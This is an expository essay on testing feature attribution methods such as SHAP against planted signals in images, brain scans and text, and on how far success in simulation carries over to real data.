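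In the benchmark from *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, the planted signal is the only clue to an image's class, and no labels are reassigned. The six classes are a circle, square or triangle, filled or empty, placed on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shape's colour, size, angle and position vary at random, and all classes share the same distribution of backgrounds. The test images use scenes not in the training set. Guessing would be right 17% of the time, but the four networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have used the shapes.

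This accuracy does not show which pixels of a shape a network used. A network can distinguish a filled circle from a filled square by the edge alone, and detecting an edge requires comparing the pixels on both sides of it. The reference answer nevertheless marks the whole shape as relevant, and any credit to the background counts as an error.

The researchers ran ten attribution methods, including KernelSHAP, mainly to find out which faithfulness metrics agree with the reference answer. Their own metric, ARCC, which combines a deletion score with measures of stability and compactness, agreed best. The shapes are often small, which gave an advantage to a metric that rewards compact maps. On the FunnyBirds pictures, ARCC did about as well as the deletion score alone.

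### Removing or swapping the signal

When the original features still predict the label, high accuracy does not show that a model uses the planted signal, so researchers also have to change the signal and check whether the predictions change. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects into real scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The object network was right 91.1% of the time on the full pictures, 93.1% without the scene and 9.7%, about chance, with only the scene. Zhou and colleagues object that pictures with a part missing are unlike the training data. This objection is weaker for the 93.1% result, since a network that stays accurate without the scene does not need it.

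Swapping one ordinary value for another avoids most of this problem. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) did this with actors' names in film reviews. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to judge whether a review was positive or negative. In 0.3% of the training reviews, they inserted one of two actors' names, one of which appeared only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones.

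They then changed only the name in each test review. With the original names, the model was right on 84% of positive reviews, but with the "negative" actor this fell to 54%. On negative reviews, the "positive" actor reduced accuracy from 70% to 33%. The average loss was 33 percentage points. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review with the wrong actor. In another experiment, each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews, and a fifth of those had the opposite label. Accuracy still fell by 4 points. Varying how often a name appears and how consistently it matches the label lets a researcher test whether attribution grows with the model's reliance on the name.

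Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether attribution scores could distinguish the planted name from a random one. LIME did this better than Integrated Gradients. Their own method did it best, but they had designed it after studying how this kind of model processed planted names. They did not test a Shapley method.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) did include one. It used 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In a second, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. The researchers trained networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the networks' AUROC scores for telling cats from dogs.

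| Watermarks during training | Tested with more on dogs | Tested with equal numbers | Tested with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| More on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Equal numbers | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The performance of the networks in the top row dropped sharply when the watermark stopped being informative, which shows that they relied on it. Those in the middle row did equally well whether or not the watermark was informative. An attribution method that describes what a network has learned should distinguish the two groups.

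Clark and colleagues found that Gradient SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values that averages gradients between the image and one or more comparison images, hardly distinguished networks trained with informative watermarks from those trained with uninformative ones. They measured the average importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole image. Among the networks trained with watermarks, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 68% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained 2%. Gradient SHAP gave the watermark high importance even in networks trained without watermarks. In a second experiment, the researchers linked the brightness of the whole image to the class. Breaking that link reduced the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.64, but the attributions again depended mainly on the test image.

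Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution depends more on visual prominence than on what the network has learned. They also reversed the coding of brightness, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones, and retrained the networks. Classification was about as good as before, but the watermark now lowered the area's importance under Gradient SHAP instead of raising it.

A comparison image made entirely of zeros would produce this reversal. Suppose a model outputs the brightness of one pixel, which is 0.9 under a bright watermark and 0.5 on average. Compared with zero, the pixel gets an attribution of 0.9. If the coding is reversed so that zero means white, the pixel's value becomes 0.1, and the same model outputs 1 minus that value. The output is still 0.9, but the all-zero image now gives 1, so the pixel gets 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Compared with the average, the pixel gets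 0.4 under both codings. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using Gradient SHAP with these settings to find shortcuts, but weaker evidence about Shapley values that use real images for comparison.

An all-zero (black) comparison image would also explain why the watermark area got only average importance in images without the watermark, even though its absence made a cat more likely. The black image has no watermark either, so comparing it with an image that lacks one gives no credit to the absence.

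### Lesions in brain scans

Clark and colleagues belong to Haufe's research group, which had earlier planted signals in medical images. In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023), Oliveira, Clark and colleagues started with brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults. They made blobs from smoothed random noise and added three to five to each image, in random places inside the brain. The blobs imitate white matter lesions, bright spots that are common in ageing brains.

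The network's task was to classify the lesions as round or irregular. Roundness was defined as 4π times the area divided by the square of the perimeter, which is 1 for a circle and 0.79 for a square. Round lesions scored above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. The more natural task of separating healthy from diseased brains would have lacked a clear reference answer for the healthy ones. All but the least retrained networks were more than 90% accurate. If the type of lesion was unrelated to the scan beneath it, the networks could only have reached that accuracy by using the lesions.

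The score was the share of the n highest-ranked pixels that lay inside the lesions, where n was the number of pixels the lesions covered in that image. Oliveira and colleagues compared the attribution methods, which included Gradient SHAP, with two edge-detection filters and with attributions for an untrained network. These controls are needed because an edge filter can find bright blobs without using a model.

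Individual explanations ranged from very good to very poor on the 2,371 images that all the networks classified correctly. Explanations were better for networks first trained on brain scans than for equally accurate networks first trained on everyday photographs. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that leftover representations of things like cats and dogs interfere with the attributions.

The score can also penalise a correct attribution. All the lesions in an image are of the same type, so a network may need only one of them. If an image has four lesions of equal size and the network uses one, a perfect attribution may score as little as 0.25. The lesion pixels show exactly where the signal is, but not which parts of it a given network uses. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), which reuses the images, nevertheless calls these pixels the "exact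 attribution ground truth". Another complication, which Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge, is that a network may use the surrounding tissue to work out what the scan looked like beneath a lesion.

Newer work tries to make the lesions more realistic. In *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (2026) trained two image generators to draw lesions inside a chosen box and leave every other pixel unchanged. They argue that handmade lesions lack clinical realism, but they trained the generators on the artificial lesions that Oliveira and colleagues made.

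Their numerical evidence is also weak. On a measure of the distance between two collections of images, the first generator's output was only slightly closer to the scans with lesions than unaltered healthy scans were (41.69 against 41.75), and the second generator's output was further away (7.61 against 5.84). The researchers point out that the unchanged background dominates this measure. The main evidence is therefore visual inspection, which revealed some failures. They plan to use real lesions next and have not yet tested any attribution methods on the generated images.

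### Gendered words

For text, Haufe's group planted signals by rewriting sentences. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle". Every sentence appears under all three labels, so the unchanged words cannot predict the label. They also made a harder dataset by changing only the words that refer to the subject, so "Aunt" stayed.

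The experiment used BERT, a language model first trained on a large body of text, and retrained different parts of it to identify which of three versions of a text it was given. Guessing would be right a third of the time, but the retrained models were right at least 98.7% of the time on the first dataset and 90.2% on the second, so they must have used the changed words.

The score was the share of total attribution that fell on those words. Unlike with the lesion score, an attribution that identifies only one of several sufficient clues can still get full marks. Integrated Gradients, LIME and Gradient SHAP did best among the attribution methods. KernelSHAP was not among them, perhaps because the default settings that Wilming and colleagues used sampled too few sets of words.

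Most methods scored below 0.25 on the harder dataset and often higher on the easier one. Part of this gap would exist even for random attributions. In the example sentence, three of the seven words are gendered and two refer to the subject, so giving every word equal credit would score 0.43 on the easier dataset and 0.29 on the harder one. The harder task also requires a model to identify which person is the subject. Other words help with that, but any credit they receive counts as an error.

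Almost every method scored higher on a small network trained only on these sentences than on BERT. Wilming and colleagues attribute BERT's lower scores partly to gender bias from its earlier training, which may lead it to associate other words with men or women. This explanation is plausible, but the small network also had only one attention layer, so the comparison does not isolate the bias. A method based on covariance scored highest, as in the group's experiment with small images. It used only each word's covariance with the label, so an attribution can score well without describing the model.

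### The real features that nobody planted

Planted signals are usually few and easy to separate from everything else. The artificial lesions appeared at random places in the brains of people aged 22 to 37. Natural white matter lesions tend to accompany other signs of ageing, and a network could use those signs too. The correct attribution would then be divided between the lesions and the rest of the brain in unknown proportions.

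Training a model on planted signals and testing it on natural ones can show how similar the two are. *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer in Cerebral Microbleed Generation and Segmentation* (2026) reports such a test for microbleeds, which are tiny traces of bleeding in the brain. The researchers added artificial microbleeds to real scans that had none, trained two kinds of detector on them and applied the detectors to real microbleeds. The artificial examples were useful for training, but the detectors differed substantially in how well they transferred to real microbleeds. The researchers suggest that transfer may fail when a detector learns peculiarities of the artificial examples. Microbleeds are also a relatively easy case, because they are small and simple and hardly affect the surrounding tissue, whereas a brain tumour can distort much of the tissue around it.

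If the labels are random, the original features carry no information about them, so the reference answer is fairly clear, but the model has no reason to learn anything about birds or tumours. Labels that keep some of their original meaning make the model more natural but the reference answer less certain.

Zhou and colleagues calculate how much credit the planted region should get by treating it and the rest of the image as two players, with accuracy as the payout. Suppose 80% of the labels keep their original value and the model is always right. Accuracy is 0.5 with neither part of the image, at most 0.8 with only the rest of the image, and 1 with the planted region. The planted region therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and at least 0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is at least 0.35, or 70% of the total gain of 0.5. In general, if a fraction r of the labels keep their original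 value, the planted region's share is at least 1.5 − r. The reference answer is therefore a range, which widens from 70–100% in this example to 50–100% when all the labels are original. In the experiments, the share SHAP gave the watermark clearly fell as r rose, but the shares it gave the other changes showed no such trend.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone interprets a real model. A hospital could plant a timestamp in its own X-rays, train a network that has to use it, and check whether its chosen attribution method finds the timestamp. This would test the method on the right kind of image, but on a different network from the one the hospital wants to understand. The hospital still wouldn't know how the real network divides its reliance between a tumour, the tissue around it and the patient's age.

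## What a pass or a failure in simulation says about real data

A hospital might argue that SHAP will probably work on its own patient records because it found the right features in published simulations. That argument needs three premises:

1. The reference answer in the simulation matches the question the hospital is asking.
2. The simulation contains whatever would make the method fail on the real records.
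3. The score gets noticeably worse when the method fails.

Any of these can be false. An engineer cannot learn which features the model uses from a test of which features are related to the outcome. A simulation with normally distributed features cannot show that a method performs badly on the long tails in real measurements of wine. And attributions of 1 and 0 get a perfect correlation score even when the true values are 0.6 and 0.4.

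A bad method passes if the simulation lacks the cause of its failure or the score cannot detect that failure. A pass is therefore weaker evidence, but a failure still counts against the method. If the reference answer addresses the wrong question, however, good methods may fail. Haufe and colleagues say that benchmarks can validate a method only partially but can refute it by counterexample. Such a refutation holds only if the reference answer suits the question. Their proposed procedure for developing attribution methods settles the question before any testing. Researchers would first find out what users need to know and turn that into a formal problem, then design a method and analyse it mathematically, and only then test it against known answers.

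### Belief after a pass and after a failure

This invented example shows how much a pass and a failure can differ as evidence. Suppose someone thinks a method has a 50% chance of being adequate for their real data. Adequate methods pass the simulation 95% of the time. Inadequate methods pass 20% of the time if the simulation contains the cause of their failure and 95% if it does not, and the two cases are equally likely. The table applies these rates to 4,000 imaginary methods.

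| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 adequate methods | 1,900 | 100 |
| 1,000 inadequate methods, cause of failure present in the simulation | 200 | 800 |
| 1,000 inadequate methods, cause of failure missing | 950 | 50 |
| **All 4,000** | 3,050 | 950 |

Of the 3,050 methods that pass, 1,900 are adequate, so a pass raises the probability that a method is adequate from 50% to about 62%. Of the 950 that fail, only 100 are adequate, so a failure lowers it to about 11%. If the simulation were certain to contain the cause of failure, a pass would raise it to about 83%.

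Running the same simulation again adds little. A second pass raises belief that the method is adequate from 62% to 66%, and further passes can never raise it above two thirds, because a method whose weakness is missing from the simulation will keep passing as often as an adequate one. A pass on a different simulation, with an independent 50% chance of containing the cause of the weakness, would raise belief to 73%. Researchers with extra computing time should therefore usually use it to test new conditions.

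Wilming and colleagues similarly want simulations with realistic, domain-specific data to become common practice, so that researchers can rule out harm from suppressor variables and other awkward properties of the data in each application. They also doubt that solutions found on linear data like their own will carry over to nonlinear data. The hospital could follow this advice by keeping its real records as the features and generating artificial outcomes from several rules. One rule might use age only to correct blood pressure, and another might use two measurements only in combination. The hospital would then train its usual kind of model on each version and run SHAP with its usual settings. The features would depend on one another exactly as they do in reality, but the hospital would still be guessing at the rule, and it could not compute exact conditional Shapley values without knowing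 the features' distribution.

Some benchmarks are designed for control rather than realism. Lee and colleagues' handcrafted networks are an example, so a pass on them gives little evidence about how a method will perform on the hospital's records. A failure can still be very informative, as with the programming error in Captum, which would affect anyone using the same function.

A failure is strong evidence against a method only if adequate methods rarely fail. If the reference measures the wrong thing, adequate methods might pass only half the time. With the other numbers unchanged, a failure would then leave the belief that the method is adequate at 54%, slightly higher than before the test, and a pass would reduce it to 47%. An engineer who wants to know which inputs a model uses is in roughly this position when reading about SHAP's moderate score on the images with suppressor pixels.

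### An impossibility theorem for rich models

A mathematical proof can cover every model in a class, which no set of simulations can do. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a negative result of this kind about whether someone who sees a feature's attribution for one case can tell how the model's output would respond to a small change in that feature. For instance, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help.

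The theorem makes two assumptions about the attribution method:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output. This is Shapley's efficiency condition.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes a class of models rich enough that, for any model in it, others behave the same way near the applicant but follow different straight-line paths elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this. Finally, some of the comparison cases must lie outside the applicant's neighbourhood, which is almost always true.

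The proof needs only models that depend on a single feature. If the output is g(income), linearity and completeness together fix the attribution of income:

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = g(x) - \mathbb{E}[g(X)]$$

The average on the right includes people whose incomes are far from the applicant's. Changing the model's outputs for those people can give the attribution any value without altering how the model behaves near the applicant.

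For example, suppose the applicant earns 50,000 and two models both put the chance of approval at 0.6. Between 45,000 and 55,000, the first model's output rises with income and the second's falls. Outside that range, we can choose the outputs so that both models have an average of 0.4. Income then has an attribution of 0.2 in both, so we can't tell from this number whether earning slightly more would raise or lower the applicant's chance of approval.

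Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of the worst case. Take any rule for guessing the direction from the attribution. Let p↑ be the rule's lowest chance of being right among models that rise near the applicant, and p↓ its lowest chance among models that fall. Then

$$p_\uparrow + p_\downarrow \le 1$$

No rule based on the attribution can guarantee better than the 1/2 + 1/2 that a coin toss achieves. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output responds to the feature at all.

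The theorem shows that two common interpretations of an attribution do not hold in general. A positive score does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero does not imply that changing the feature would leave the output the same. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that made the second inference, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. Better estimation would not solve the problem, since the attributions in the loan example are exact.

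The mistake can occur with ordinary models, such as the family ax² − x. If we explain the output at x = 1 using comparison cases for which x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1, while the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. If a = 1, the attribution is −0.6 although the output is rising. The attribution and the slope have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time if a comes from a standard normal distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the error rate for families like this one lies between 25% and 50%.

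#### Where the theorem leaves room for success

The proof depends on being free to change the model's outputs far from the case being explained, which is impossible with a linear model. A linear model's marginal Shapley values are β(x − μ), so dividing by the feature's difference from its average, x − μ, recovers the slope β exactly. A simulation in which SHAP reveals the direction of every effect in linear models can therefore be sound. The theorem shows only that this success does not extend to all neural networks without a further assumption about them.

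That assumption may sometimes be true, because networks trained on real data are not arbitrary members of their class. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that the data or the training process might add structure that makes attributions more informative. The theorem also concerns the attribution for a single case. In the loan example, comparing the attributions at incomes of 49,000 and 51,000 would reveal the direction.

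The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they moved a feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded whether the network's output was higher on average when the feature was raised or when it was lowered. They could get this reference answer on real data because the question concerned only the network's outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

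SHAP probably did poorly partly because of how the researchers used it. They predicted a rise whenever the attribution was above some threshold, regardless of whether the feature was above or below its average. That rule would give the wrong answer even for the linear risk score described earlier, where a patient's lack of exercise got a positive attribution. Integrated Gradients generally did better when its comparison point was each feature's minimum instead of zero, which was the average in the tables. This fits the explanation, since no value can be below the minimum. The experiment is good evidence against treating the sign of a SHAP value as a direction for change, but weaker evidence that the values contain no information about direction.

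Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01 or more, and suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does. One can try random values in that range and see whether the output moves. For n queries, allowed change δ, output change ε and maximum rate of change L, the chance of detecting a model that does respond is

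$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With these numbers, five queries give a 92% chance of detection, and a model that does not respond never triggers a false alarm. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten features, the researchers calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

When users can pose their question as a direct query, they can test the real model and do not have to rely on success in a simulation. But direct queries do not divide a prediction among its features, and a doctor cannot use them to learn what causes a disease.

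### Calibration with known samples

Testing an attribution method on a simulation with a reference answer is like calibrating an instrument on a known sample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists calibration among the strategies physicists and chemists use to decide whether to trust an instrument on samples whose true values they don't know. Before trusting a new spectrometer on an unfamiliar substance, for example, a physicist can check that it reproduces the Balmer series, a well-known set of wavelengths emitted by hydrogen. Success strengthens belief in the instrument's other results, and failure gives good reason to question them.

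Calibration works only if the known sample affects the instrument in the same way as the unknown one. Physicists argued over this after Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves and six other experiments found none. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their own detectors and found that they could detect the pulses but that Weber's method of analysis could not.

The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *Changing Order* (1985) that this need not have ended the dispute, because one can always ask whether an artificial force mimics a gravitational wave. Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the pulses as a fair test. Collins calls the underlying problem the experimenters' regress. A good detector gives correct results, but when nobody has seen the phenomenon before, the only way to know which results are correct is to have a good detector.

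The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sides with Weber's critics, who had exchanged data and programs and found no signal when they tried Weber's own analysis on their data. Weber had also admitted to a programming error that produced false coincidences between two detectors. No single check was decisive, but together they made the critics' results far more credible. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* adds that the gravitational wave case is unusual. In most experiments the known signal is clearly adequate, and where this is doubtful, physicists put considerable effort into demonstrating it.

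Testing an attribution method in simulation is more like Weber's situation than the spectrometer's. A spectrometer separates light by wavelength, and the theory of how it does so applies equally to light from hydrogen and from any other source. The accuracy of an attribution method may depend on the number of features, how they vary together, the shape of the model and the software's settings. A simulation can differ from a hospital's records in any of these ways, and there is no general theory for deciding which differences are safe to ignore.

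#### A check that medical laboratories use

Medical laboratories have a formal way of testing whether a known sample is a fair substitute for real ones. They call a reference material commutable if two measurement procedures relate to each other in the same way on that material as on patient samples. Suppose a procedure is accurate on patients' blood but reads 90 on a reference material that contains 100 units of lead. A laboratory that adjusted its instrument to read 100 on that material would then report every patient's lead as 11% too high.

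*Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration* (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025) reports this check on three reference materials for metals in blood. The manufacturing process gave reason for concern because it involved breaking open the blood cells, adding calcium and freeze-drying the result. The researchers sent 18 samples of the materials, mixed in random order with 42 ordinary blood samples, to laboratories that used either a slow procedure based on acid digestion or a faster one based on dilution. Most verdicts were inconclusive, even though the quantity was well defined and there was a trusted procedure for comparison.

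Researchers can copy this check when they care only about estimation error. They can run a fast algorithm and an exact calculation of marginal Shapley values on simulated and real models, and see whether the gap between the two methods is similar in both settings. They can't check which features matter in the data this way, because nobody has a slower, trusted procedure for finding them in the real records.

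One could still compare two imperfect methods. If SHAP and LIME agree closely in a simulation but hardly at all on the hospital's records, the simulation must lack something that affects at least one of them. Similar levels of agreement in the two settings would be only mildly reassuring, because both methods could still be accurate in one and wrong in the other.

### Simulations chosen to suit a method

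The calculation with 4,000 methods assumed that researchers report every result. In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) show what can happen when some results go unreported. They invented a prediction method, AINET, that adjusts an elastic net using importance scores from a random forest, and they had no reason to think it would help. They then registered a detailed plan to compare it with established methods across 128 simulated scenarios. As expected, AINET performed almost identically to an ordinary elastic net.

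Pawel and colleagues then made their method, AINET, look good in three steps. They changed the simulated data by adding a nonlinear effect and making most features irrelevant. They dropped the ordinary elastic net from the comparison. They reported only the scenarios with few events, such as deaths, for each feature in the model. AINET now appeared to beat its established competitors. They could have justified every step to a reviewer, for instance by saying that journals want concise results or that the method was meant for data with many features.

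Selective reporting can remove most of the value of a pass. Suppose researchers try five independent versions of a simulation and report only the best result. If an inadequate method passes 20% of the time when a simulation contains the cause of its failure, it will pass at least one of five such versions about 67% of the time. With the other numbers as before, a reported pass would raise belief that the method is adequate from 50% to only 54%, instead of 62%. Even if every version contained the cause of failure, a reported pass would raise belief to 60%, instead of 83%.

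Researchers can also make rival methods fail by tuning their own method carefully and leaving the rivals on default settings. Pawel and colleagues list this as a questionable practice, and stress that honest researchers may do such things unknowingly. A rival's failure in a paper that introduces a new method is therefore weaker evidence than the same failure in a neutral comparison. KernelSHAP is especially vulnerable because its error depends heavily on how many sets of features the researchers choose to use.

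Attribution studies require even more choices than the AINET study did. The simulated outcome is the obvious standard of accuracy when comparing prediction methods, but researchers comparing attribution methods must also choose what the reference answer describes and what replaces an unknown feature. Either choice can determine which method performs best. Haufe and colleagues warn that when developers choose their own experiments, the abilities they report may be coincidental rather than systematic. *RealCause* (2020) describes a related problem in estimating treatment effects. Researchers who propose a new estimator naturally prefer simulated data with the properties it was built to handle, so results from different papers cannot be fairly compared.

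Pawel and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Researchers can write a protocol before the main simulation, register it publicly and record any later changes with dates.
- They can hide the names of the methods until the analysis is complete, or let one team generate the data and another analyse it.
- They can work with people who know the competing methods well.
- They can share their code and show how the results change under different reasonable choices.
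- Reviewers can ask for conditions in which the new method ought to do badly or break down.

Searching for conditions that break a method looks like the most valuable remedy for transfer to real data, because it directly raises the chance that a simulation contains the cause of failure. The other remedies mainly protect the value a pass already has. Registration is also easy to defeat, as Pawel and colleagues admit, because a researcher can run simulations until the results look right and only then write the protocol. Using separate teams is harder to get around, because people who do not know the rule that generated the data cannot tune a method to match it.

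### Whether rankings carry over to real data

Researchers often use simulations to choose between methods, so it matters whether the best method in a simulation is also the best on real data. The MSE_v score allows a partial check for estimates of conditional Shapley values. In Olsen and Christensen's comparison, the Gaussian method's success with simulated normal features did not fully carry over to real datasets. No such score exists for attributions meant to show what matters in the data, so researchers cannot check whether simulation rankings of these attributions hold on real data, where the features' true relevance is unknown.

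The closest evidence comes from research on treatment effects, where a randomised trial can sometimes provide a trustworthy answer for checking estimates made from ordinary medical records. *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* (2020) compares estimators on four kinds of data: existing features combined with outcomes generated by an invented formula, randomised trials, detailed simulators, and computer systems on which researchers can try every treatment on the same task. The estimators differed much more from one another on the data with invented outcomes than on the other three kinds, where many modern methods performed about equally well. One explanation the paper offers is that the invented formulas were far more complex than the relationships that arise naturally. If so, someone choosing an estimator based on the invented outcomes would have given weight to differences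 that hardly matter in practice.

In *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (2026), the best strategies on average were the X-learner and DragonNet on partly simulated data, but the DR-learner and the R-learner on real data. The paper suggests that a simulation can favour estimators whose assumptions happen to match the way it generates data. The real-data rankings use metrics that do not require the true effects, so they are less reliable than a comparison with trials would be. But the paper applied these metrics to both kinds of data, which makes it less likely that the metrics alone caused the change in ranking.

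*Towards Optimal Estimators for Randomized Control Trials* (2026) cites earlier work from 2021 that also found large differences between rankings on synthetic and real data. It points out that no theory guarantees a relationship between the two, and warns that researchers might choose whichever synthetic setting favours their preferred method. Its solution is to evaluate estimators on collections of real trials that measured the same outcome. Attribution research has no equivalent collections.

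*Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence from tests of simulators built from a real dataset. The better simulator, which used a language model to generate the features, correctly predicted the direction of every estimator's bias and came close on the sizes. One estimator's bias was −0.0029 in the simulation and −0.0012 in the real benchmark, and another's was 0.0202 and 0.0243. The simulator also nearly reproduced the real ranking. A simulator based on a GAN, an older kind of generative network, produced errors much larger than the real ones for several estimators.

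Rankings can therefore carry over to real data when the simulator is good enough, at least for treatment effects. A hospital choosing an attribution method should give more weight to simulations built from its own records than to a general benchmark, and little weight to small differences in either. But the treatment-effect researchers could tell the good simulator from the bad one only by comparing both with a real benchmark. If the hospital built the same two kinds of simulator from its records and they produced different rankings of SHAP and other methods, it would have no such benchmark for deciding which ranking to trust.
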